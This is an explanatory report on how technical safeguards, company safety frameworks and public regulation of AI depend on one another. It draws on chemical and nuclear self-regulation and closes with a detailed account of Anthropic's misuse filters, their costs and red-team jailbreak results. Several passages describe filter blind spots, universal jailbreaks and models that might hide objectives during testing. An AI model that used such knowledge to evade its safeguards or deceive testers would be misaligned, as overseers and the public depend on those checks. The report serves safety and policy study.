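# How technical safeguards, company self-governance and public regulation of AI depend on one another

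## The three layers and how they are meant to work together

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the set of processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. It includes engineering, company policy and law, each of which depends on the other two. Much of the debate about how to govern AI is about how much any one of them can achieve alone.

The engineering part consists of *technical safeguards*, measures built into or around an AI system that make harm less likely. For example, if someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, a second model that screens the conversation, called a misuse filter or classifier, can block the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, groups safeguards by when they act. Some shape the model during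 training, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the data. Others, such as filters and human approval, restrict the model while it is in use. Watermarks and similar tools help people trace AI-made material afterwards.

*Company self-governance* covers the rules, offices and promises that a developer adopts without being legally required to, such as a rule that no model goes on sale until staff have tested it for dangerous capabilities. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually put such rules in a *safety framework*, a published document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and sets out what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

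*Public regulation* means binding government rules and the inspections, penalties and liability that enforce them. One example is a law that requires a developer to report a serious accident to a state agency. Delivery vans are subject to the same three layers of control. The manufacturer fits a speed limiter, the employer requires drivers to take breaks, and the state sets a speed limit and pays police to enforce it.

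| | Technical safeguards | Company self-governance | Public regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The developer, or whoever else runs the model | The company's managers and board | Legislatures, regulators and courts |
| How fast it can change | Hours for a filter setting, months for retraining | As soon as managers decide | Usually years for a major law |
| What happens when someone ignores it | A user has to find a way round it; the operator can switch it off | Nothing automatic: criticism, resignations, perhaps lost customers | Fines, lawsuits or orders to stop, if an authority finds out and acts |

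The best AI systems improve from month to month, so a law can be out of date before it takes effect. A company can keep up because it can tighten a filter overnight, but it can also loosen the filter just as quickly.

### Six links

Companies install the safeguards. A filter uses extra computing power on every conversation it screens, and the company has to decide how strict to make it, how many harmless requests it may block by mistake, and whether to keep paying for it.

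Safeguards, in turn, let companies keep their promises. Most safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments. For example, a company may promise to add stronger filters and tighter security if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. That promise reduces risk only to the extent that the filters and security work. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed such a threshold, and they applied the heightened safeguards as a precaution. Companies do, then, sometimes act on these commitments, though Bengio and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to validate a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before a release.

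Regulation gives companies reasons to act that the market does not supply. Many harms from AI are *externalities*, meaning they fall on people other than the one whose decision causes them. When someone uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, for example, the developer may suffer none of the harm. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. A rule that binds every competitor removes most of that disadvantage, at least within one jurisdiction.

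Companies have information that regulators lack, including what data went into a model, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Regulators therefore rely on companies to understand the risk, although companies have the most to lose if it looks alarming. This is one reason recent laws include incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

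Regulation can also require safeguards directly. Measurement makes rules enforceable, because an authority cannot punish a breach that nobody can detect. Measurement does not make a model safer, but it belongs to the technical layer because it requires the same engineers and the same access to models. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared official documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the tools then available, and found many rules that depended on tools that did not exist. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission. But outsiders had no way to verify that someone was training a large model, so the rule relied on developers to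 come forward. The threshold is also becoming a less reliable sign of capability, because developers now improve models by using more computation when they answer as well as when they train.

Four of these six links directly involve the developer. The other two, between regulation and safeguards, also depend on the developer in practice, because a legislature that requires a filter needs a company to build it. Tshilidzi Marwala's essay for the United Nations University, *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* (2026), divides the subject into law, governance and the balancing of trade-offs, but describes a similar dependence, in which law mostly assigns responsibility after harm has happened and governance that could prevent the harm often has no force without law.

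### Law that works through code

Four accounts of how to combine such layers come from outside frontier AI. The best known, Lessig's *The Law of the Horse* (1999), dates from the early internet and argues that four kinds of constraint regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Lessig used "architecture" to mean the physical world as people find it and, in cyberspace, the software and hardware, which he called code. Architecture, such as a brick wall, constrains people immediately, while law and norms work largely by punishing them afterwards.

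The four constraints act on each other, and Lessig was most interested in how law can act through the other three. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, but it can also act through the market by taxing cigarettes, through norms by paying for an advertising campaign, or through what he called the "code" of cigarettes by making manufacturers cut the nicotine. His internet example was a statute to keep pornography from children. Websites could not see that a user was a child, as a shopkeeper can, so a law that depended on age was hard to enforce online. Lessig proposed a law requiring browser makers to add a children's mode, which would signal to websites that the user was a minor, and requiring websites to block harmful material when they received the signal. He thought this would be easy to enforce because two companies made 90% of browsers and were "too prominent to hide".

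Lessig's scheme fits frontier AI fairly well because a handful of developers make the models that most applications run on. A legislature that wants to change what millions of users can do with AI can regulate those few companies. The scheme fits badly when developers lose control of the code, as with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Lessig also doesn't treat company self-governance as a separate layer. He treats the firm that writes the code mainly as a target for regulation, whereas a frontier developer also sets its own rules about the code and lobbies on the law.

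*Regulation by Software* (2005) argues that software is a kind of regulation of its own, not comparable to walls, because it follows rigid rules, can be opaque to the people it constrains, is impossible for them to ignore, and is prone to sudden failure. The risk of sudden failure matters for safeguards because a filter may stop nothing once a flaw in it is known, whereas a speed limit still slows traffic when some drivers break it.

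### Company rules with the state behind them

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) observed that companies are often better than the state at policing themselves but often less willing to do it. He described an Australian drug factory with an American parent company. Headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, and they usually stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector once a year, for a day, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Company inspectors could also set traps. One manager slipped under-strength samples into his laboratory's work to see whether the staff would report them, which no government inspector had the legal power to do. Yet Braithwaite judged that voluntary programmes mostly stopped violations that cost the company money or that it could prevent at no net cost. Managers commonly ignored advice that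 went much further.

His remedy, *enforced self-regulation*, runs as follows:

- The government compels each company to write rules fitted to its own circumstances.
- A public agency hears comments from citizens' groups and other interested parties, then approves the rules or sends them back as too weak.
- The company sets up and pays for its own independent inspectors, and government inspectors check that this group is independent and tough.
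- If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
- Breaking the approved rules is an offence, even though the company wrote them.

Braithwaite's interviews with over 200 senior executives are good evidence about who inspects better. They are weaker evidence that the whole scheme would reduce harm, because aviation, mining and pharmaceuticals had adopted only parts of it. A purely voluntary safety framework has only the first item on the list, rules written by the company. Nobody outside the company has to approve those rules, and breaking them is not in itself an offence.

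Ayres and Braithwaite took the idea further in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), best known for its *enforcement pyramid*. According to *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), a regulator begins at the wide base by explaining the purpose of a rule and asking for compliance, moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and holds criminal penalties and the loss of a licence in reserve at the top. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* uses game theory to describe the logic, in which the regulator answers refusal with something harsher and returns to gentle methods as soon as the firm complies. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation*, a page on his own website, that firms cooperate at the lower levels because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. He also holds that a regulator alone with an industry will end up captured by its money, and that some third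 party must be involved.

Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, criticizes scholars for reducing the theory to the pyramid and dropping the larger questions about how to regulate a capitalist economy. The warning applies to AI, because people still disagree about what the rules should require, and a ladder of penalties doesn't help resolve that disagreement. Clarke (2019), in *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, would take the drafting away from the companies. In his version of co-regulation, parliament sets the requirements and sanctions, and an independent body with members from every affected group, including the public, writes the detailed obligations.

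### Regulating the plan

A government that does not know which safeguard works best can still require a company to find out. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe what a firm does, such as which equipment it must use. Performance-based rules set a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. Management-based rules intervene earlier, at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to study its hazards, decide how to control them, write the procedures down and check that they work.

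Their main example is food. American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which detects rotten meat but misses most microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at each stage of processing, identify the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any deviation and keep records. The plants chose the limits and the methods. Unlike the regulator in Braithwaite's model, the department did not approve plans in advance, but its inspectors could read the records, take samples and find a plant in violation if its plan was inadequate.

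Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach suits industries in which firms differ widely and the harm is hard to measure from outside. Frontier AI looks like such an industry, since nobody can measure a developer's rate of catastrophes when there have been none. A safety framework also already resembles a food-safety plan, with hazards, thresholds and prescribed responses. But a food inspector who doubts a plan can send meat to a laboratory, whereas tests of an AI model before release do not reliably predict what it will do in use. A regulator can therefore confirm that a developer has a plan and follows it, and still be unsure that the plan works.

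### Defence in depth and its arithmetic

Safety engineers have long assumed that every protection sometimes fails and that the remedy is to use several, an approach called *defence in depth*. People usually picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice has holes but other slices cover most of them. Bengio and colleagues compare it with controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut infections substantially.

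How much the stack helps depends on whether the protections fail in the same places. Suppose that 10,000 dangerous requests reach a chatbot with three protections, each of which misses 10% of them. If the failures are independent, so that a miss by one protection makes a miss by another no more likely, then 1,000 requests get past the first, 100 of those get past the second and 10 get past the third. The share that gets through is

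0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose the failures share a cause. Perhaps all three protections were trained on English examples, and the 1,000 requests they miss are in a language that was rare in the training data, a known weakness of current safeguards. Then all three miss the same 1,000 requests, so 10% get through and two of the protections add nothing. In general, the share that gets through is the chance that the first protection misses a request, times the chance that the second misses it *given that the first has*, times the chance that the third misses it given that both have. Multiplying the three headline rates gives the correct share only if the failures are independent.

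Even a small overlap in what the protections miss lets many more requests through. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 requests use a trick that defeats all three protections, and the failures are otherwise independent. Each protection then misses 900 of the remaining 9,900, or one in eleven, so about 7 of those get past all three. Adding the 100 gives a total of about 107, roughly ten times as many as under full independence. A fourth and a fifth protection with the same blind spot would barely change the total, because the 100 would still get through.

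Attackers make safeguards more likely to fail, because they choose their requests and try again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore also watch for accounts that keep trying, and close them.

Shared causes of failure are common in AI. Models from different developers seem to process information in similar ways, and thousands of applications may run on one model. The shared cause can also be organisational. If one company owns and funds three filters, a single decision can remove all of them. That decision would not remove a control held by someone else, such as a check on who buys the laboratory reagents for a biological attack. This is the best argument for having three layers run by different people. The argument weakens the more a regulator relies on the company's own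 reports, because the regulator will then miss whatever the company misses. Bengio and colleagues add that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less about diffuse effects on society.

### Technical AI governance

Engineering that supports rules for AI, as distinct from engineering that makes models safer, is called technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) gave the term its current use, defining it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Such work can identify where rules are needed, for example where progress in video generation could lead to convincing fakes, and it can inform a choice between policies. It can also improve the options, for example with test methods that let an auditor examine a model without seeing inside it.

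The paper maps the field as a grid. One side lists what AI consists of or depends on: data, computing power, models and deployment. The other lists what a governing body might want to be able to do, such as assess a system, get access to it, verify claims about it and secure it against theft or tampering. Most cells contain unsolved problems, such as how to verify which chips ran which computation. Reuel and colleagues warn against techno-solutionism, the habit of relying on technical fixes for questions that are partly about values, and say that solving every problem they list would not solve AI governance. Some of the tools could also do harm. For example, a chip that reports what it computes can expose a secret training run, but it can also help a government spy on legitimate users.

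Much has been built since, more of it to measure what models do than to check whether claims about them hold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the first *evaluation* and the second *verification*. Evaluation has grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research now test models from frontier developers before release, under voluntary agreements. There are many candidate mechanisms for verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms in or around chips, and *Beyond Training* (2026) does the same for mechanisms that act while a model runs. In the latter, "deployable" means only that the underlying commercial technology is in production use. The reporting of capability tests earns that rating, for example, although the developer publishes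 only a description of its own results, with no independent or cryptographic proof.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Position*, call the resulting shortfall the *audit gap*. They rank access to a model in five steps: watching its behaviour, reading the developer's documents, partial access to the model's internals, full access to them, and inspectors embedded by the state. For each law or guideline, they compare the access needed to produce the evidence it relies on with the access that outside testers routinely get. All seven instruments they examined closely had a gap. This is partly because behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but cannot in principle distinguish a model that hides an objective during testing from one that has no such objective. Methods that read a model's internal activity do better. In one experiment they caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while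 wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but the experimenters had access to the model's internals, which outside testers seldom get. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding involves judgement, and it reflects the access agreements of 2024 and 2025. They also accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias.

In several cases, then, methods exist that people don't yet have full permission to use, and developers mostly control that permission. Developers also run the filters, set the thresholds and publish the test results. The four accounts don't settle whether the technical layer works only when developers want it to. The answer depends on what companies have done when keeping a safeguard went against their interests, and on whether anyone else could make them keep it.

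## Chemicals and nuclear power: what happened when industries policed themselves

Frontier developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023, so it is too early to measure whether they reduce harm. Older industries offer better evidence. The American chemical industry has run a self-regulation programme since 1989, and economists could compare the companies that joined with those that did not.

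### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them.

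The codes specified what companies had to do, but not how much they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company choose the target. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the first decade. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

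Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Optimists thought laggards would feel embarrassed in front of their peers, managers would absorb new values, and members would teach each other better methods. Pessimists thought dirty companies would join to hide among clean ones, and that members would do little because outsiders could not tell the difference.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested these predictions on about 1,500 firms with 3,606 factories, from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of emissions that federal law requires factories to report. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and line of business typically emitted each year, and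 scored every factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

The companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in their line of business, and they improved no faster than non-members after joining. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but most of the speed-up came from non-members. After 1989 the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and the average member's by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it.

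In some of King and Lenox's models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with its own earlier record, a method that can estimate the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up members' improvement than that it had slowed it down.

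### Better estimates, and one that disagrees

Companies choose whether to join, which makes the comparison difficult. If firms with stubborn pollution problems join to get help, they will improve slowly whether or not the programme works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Suppose that local pressure in New Jersey gives Dow Chemical a reason to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member's plant too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes, the programme is the likelier cause. (This assumes that cleaner methods developed at one plant do not spread to the company's others.)

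A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled roughly four years of progress. An earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, put the effect between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. The evidence that Responsible Care made pollution worse is therefore shaky, but the evidence that it did not substantially reduce pollution is much firmer, since three analyses with different methods all failed to find a substantial reduction.

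Membership does, however, appear to have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants over the same years, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That is less than a quarter of the first estimate, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

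One likely reason the programme reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on outsiders. That would fit Braithwaite's observation that voluntary programmes mostly stop the violations that cost the company money. It also suggests that AI companies will police themselves better against failures that hurt them, such as the theft of a model, than against harm to strangers.

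### Adding outside certification

Critics had blamed the programme's weakness on the lack of independent checks, and the industry added them. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that industry representatives answered King and Lenox by pointing to a modernized management system and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain outside certification.

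Two studies found that adding third-party certification to the chemical industry's voluntary program had no statistically significant effect on emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but not the large improvement reformers had hoped for.

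Certifying that a company has a management system does not confirm that the system cuts pollution. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China still chose how far to comply with the standard according to what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties the firms expected.

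### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best-known success is in nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran America's reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a presidential commission had recommended. The standard account, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), draws on well over one hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards.

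INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff on loan from other plants, who know where to look for problems. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to these teams and partly to what follows the inspection, when the plant gets a numerical grade and its chief executive attends the debriefing. INPO keeps the grades confidential, which makes it easier to use tough language, but a bad grade brings pressure from other companies and can raise the plant's insurance rates. INPO also works exclusively on safety.

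The companies had strong reasons to care about the safety of each other's plants. The operators are the "hostages" of Rees's title because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor. If a major accident exhausts a plant's private insurance, the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, also requires all the other operators to contribute. Reddy, writing on insurance and liability for AI, argues that this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. According to Jack Devanney, a writer on nuclear power and a scathing critic of the official regulator, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

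That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses reactors, inspects them and fines companies for violations, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The arrangement resembles enforced self-regulation in that private inspectors do much of the inspection work and a public body can act on what they find.

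People have disagreed about whether a body like INPO could replace federal regulation. INPO's record better supports using such a body alongside regulation, since INPO has never operated without the NRC. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, published in INPO's first year, presented the institute as the prototype of a private system that could replace the NRC. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered an equivalent for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said that any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

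The evidence for INPO is also weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every company with an operating reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after the accident. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is typical of concentrated industries, where almost all firms adopt a programme at once. The same problem would arise with frontier AI.

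The arrangement is not secure either. In 2017 the industry proposed that the NRC drop its engineering inspections and let companies assess themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the plan in *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017). Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining INPO, whose peer pressure works only on companies that accept it.

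### Inspections and threats

Public regulators evidently matter to self-regulation, but inspecting companies and threatening them have different effects. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out which of those that had promised to police themselves did so.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel's explanation is that enforcement can strengthen or undermine a company's own wish to comply. A company that promises under threat may mainly want the threat to go away. Close inspection shows a willing company that its rivals are not getting away with cheating. Regulators tend to threaten facilities that already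 have problems, so those problems, rather than the threats, may explain part of the difference.

Facilities with poor records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that voluntarily reporting one's own violations reliably predicted better compliance later, but only among facilities whose records were already clean. Self-regulation therefore does least for the companies that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that it can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

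The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began under heavy pressure and still seems to have worked, so an industry's promise to police itself can hold even when made under threat. But inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stayed after the immediate threat had passed.

### What frontier AI shares with these industries

King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, lists what effective programmes tend to have: pressure from campaign groups or a threat of regulation; clear, impartial evaluation, often by third parties; and a forum for revising the rules. Experience in the chemical and nuclear industries suggests further conditions.

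| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 firms | Every company with an operating reactor | A handful of leading developers |
| Who checks | The member itself | INPO teams with staff from other plants | The developer, and outside testers it admits |
| Cost of another company's accident | Damaged reputation | Damaged reputation and a share of the bill | Damaged reputation, to an uncertain degree |
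| Competition between members | Ordinary | Weak, because the state regulated electricity | Intense |
| Measure of safety | Public emissions data, but no required level | Numerical grades | None agreed |
| Who can punish | The association, which never expelled anyone | The NRC, with fines and shutdowns | No federal licensing body with inspectors |

The most encouraging similarity is the small number of companies. They also have a place to meet, since every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the same industry forum, according to Lawfare. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) compare AI with aviation and nuclear power and argue that voluntary initiatives can play an important role because they draw on the companies' own expertise.

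Shared reputation is less dependable. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, which gives them some reason to watch each other. But customers can tell AI companies apart and may move to a rival, whereas people frightened by one reactor tend to fear them all. King and Lenox add that an industry can protect its reputation by changing what people think as well as by fixing the problem. Unlike fishermen, who eventually run out of fish if they overfish, a chemical company suffers from its pollution only if people notice and object.

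Competition makes this harder for AI developers, which guard their methods closely. In 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so a manager who lent an engineer to inspect another company's plant was not helping a rival. RAND examined seven American security compliance regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries, and says that competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise doubts about whether self-regulation is adequate for AI security.

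The lack of an agreed measure may be the most serious gap. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which officials sort into hazard categories, each with required safeguards. It proposes a similar scale for AI and independent examiners inside the companies. The history of Responsible Care supports this, because outsiders learned that the programme was failing only after a law had forced factories to report their emissions. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. There is no comparable public record of the harm done by each AI developer's models.

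The AI industry's own promises now include independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes one such promise, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that such promises need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The chemical industry's experience with outside certification supports this argument.

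## Filters against misuse, and what becomes of them when a model is published

Technical safeguards are strongest when a developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can then screen every request and answer, and can change the screening for all users at once. In the best-documented case, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, filters requests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and about cyberattacks. Anthropic produced most of the evidence on how well these filters work, although government institutes and other outsiders have tested them too.

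### How a misuse filter works

Staff first write down what the filter should block. This is hard because a criminal and someone trying to stop one may ask for the same thing. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Writing ransomware is prohibited use. Writing an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a system, is high-risk dual use, because companies also hire professionals to attack their own networks. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and debugging is benign. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic designed a filter to block all requests for ransomware and exploits, block many low-risk dual-use requests, and allow debugging.

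Language models then write large numbers of artificial training conversations, some of which break the rules, and a smaller model learns from them to score how dangerous a conversation looks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one round of this work. Staff rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests.

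The company must also choose the score at which the filter blocks. Anthropic deliberately sets it low enough to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the *safety margin*. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but annoys more legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for that model's cyber filter was much wider than in any earlier launch.

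Screening every conversation with a large filter takes a lot of computation, so newer systems do it in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at Anthropic. Its first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. For each token, or piece of a word, the probe multiplies thousands of internal values by learned weights and adds up the results to get a danger score. It averages the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not set it off. The model has already computed the internal values, so the probe adds very little work. In one example in the paper, it needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate filter.

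If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate filter model reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score.

Out of every 100,000 requests in a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5,500 to the separate filter, and the whole system flagged about 50. The combination works well because a probe and a filter model tend to make different mistakes. Two filter models make more similar mistakes, so adding a second filter model helps less. Reading the question and answer together also closed a gap in Anthropic's earlier filters, which examined them separately and could miss an exchange in which neither looked dangerous by itself.

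When a filter on a Fable model is triggered, a weaker model usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them.

The last step is monitoring, in which Anthropic reviews past use for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal. This requires stored conversations, which many business customers do not want Anthropic to keep. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a compromise in which the customer stores the data on its own cloud systems and, by default, does any human review itself. This protects the customer's privacy, but the people checking for misuse may then work for the organisation where it is happening.

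### What the filters cost

Sharma and colleagues published the first version of these filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, with the older filters at 100 | Serious breaches found in testing | Share of real requests refused |
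|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, reading question and answer separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter reading both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older filters still added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, the newest design would add less than 1%. Most of the fall in refusals came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but in their own comparison the older type of filter had a rate of only 0.073%.

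An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are blocked most. Most people never ask about viruses, but nearly all of a virologist's questions are about them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. The August 2026 revision cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and classroom questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists still could not use the model for their research.

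A filter may block fewer requests because it is more accurate or because its rules are more permissive. With the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cyber-filter interventions per session of its coding tool. Part of the drop came from better accuracy and part from a decision to let the model search for software flaws, though still not write exploits for them. Neither announcement gave a figure for the dangerous requests that the revised filters missed, so outsiders could see how much more convenient the filters had become but not how much protection, if any, the changes had removed.

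### What testers found

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works across a whole class of dangerous requests. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for them by attacking its systems, a practice known as red-teaming. Testers of the newest design spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. Nobody got all eight, but the testers found one serious breach, meaning an attack that got more than five of the answers in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

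That is a strong result, but a single breach is too few to measure an improvement precisely. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaches. If attempts were independent and the new design were no better, there would still be roughly a 12% chance of seeing one breach or none. The testers also do not represent the most determined attackers. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts outside the paid programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

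Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Two techniques that worked against the older filters cut a Claude model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other, because the model had to work in a contorted way. A dangerous answer obtained like this may therefore be wrong. But the two drops were very different in size, and someone may find a technique that reduces accuracy less.

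The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although its experts were taking longer to find them in some models. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, put the increase at roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Several hours of expert work would deter many amateurs but very few states. The institute also found that robustness varied widely between systems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, it attributed the differences mainly to how much effort and money each company had put into its safeguards. The quality of technical safeguards therefore depends heavily on how much a company's managers decide to invest in them.

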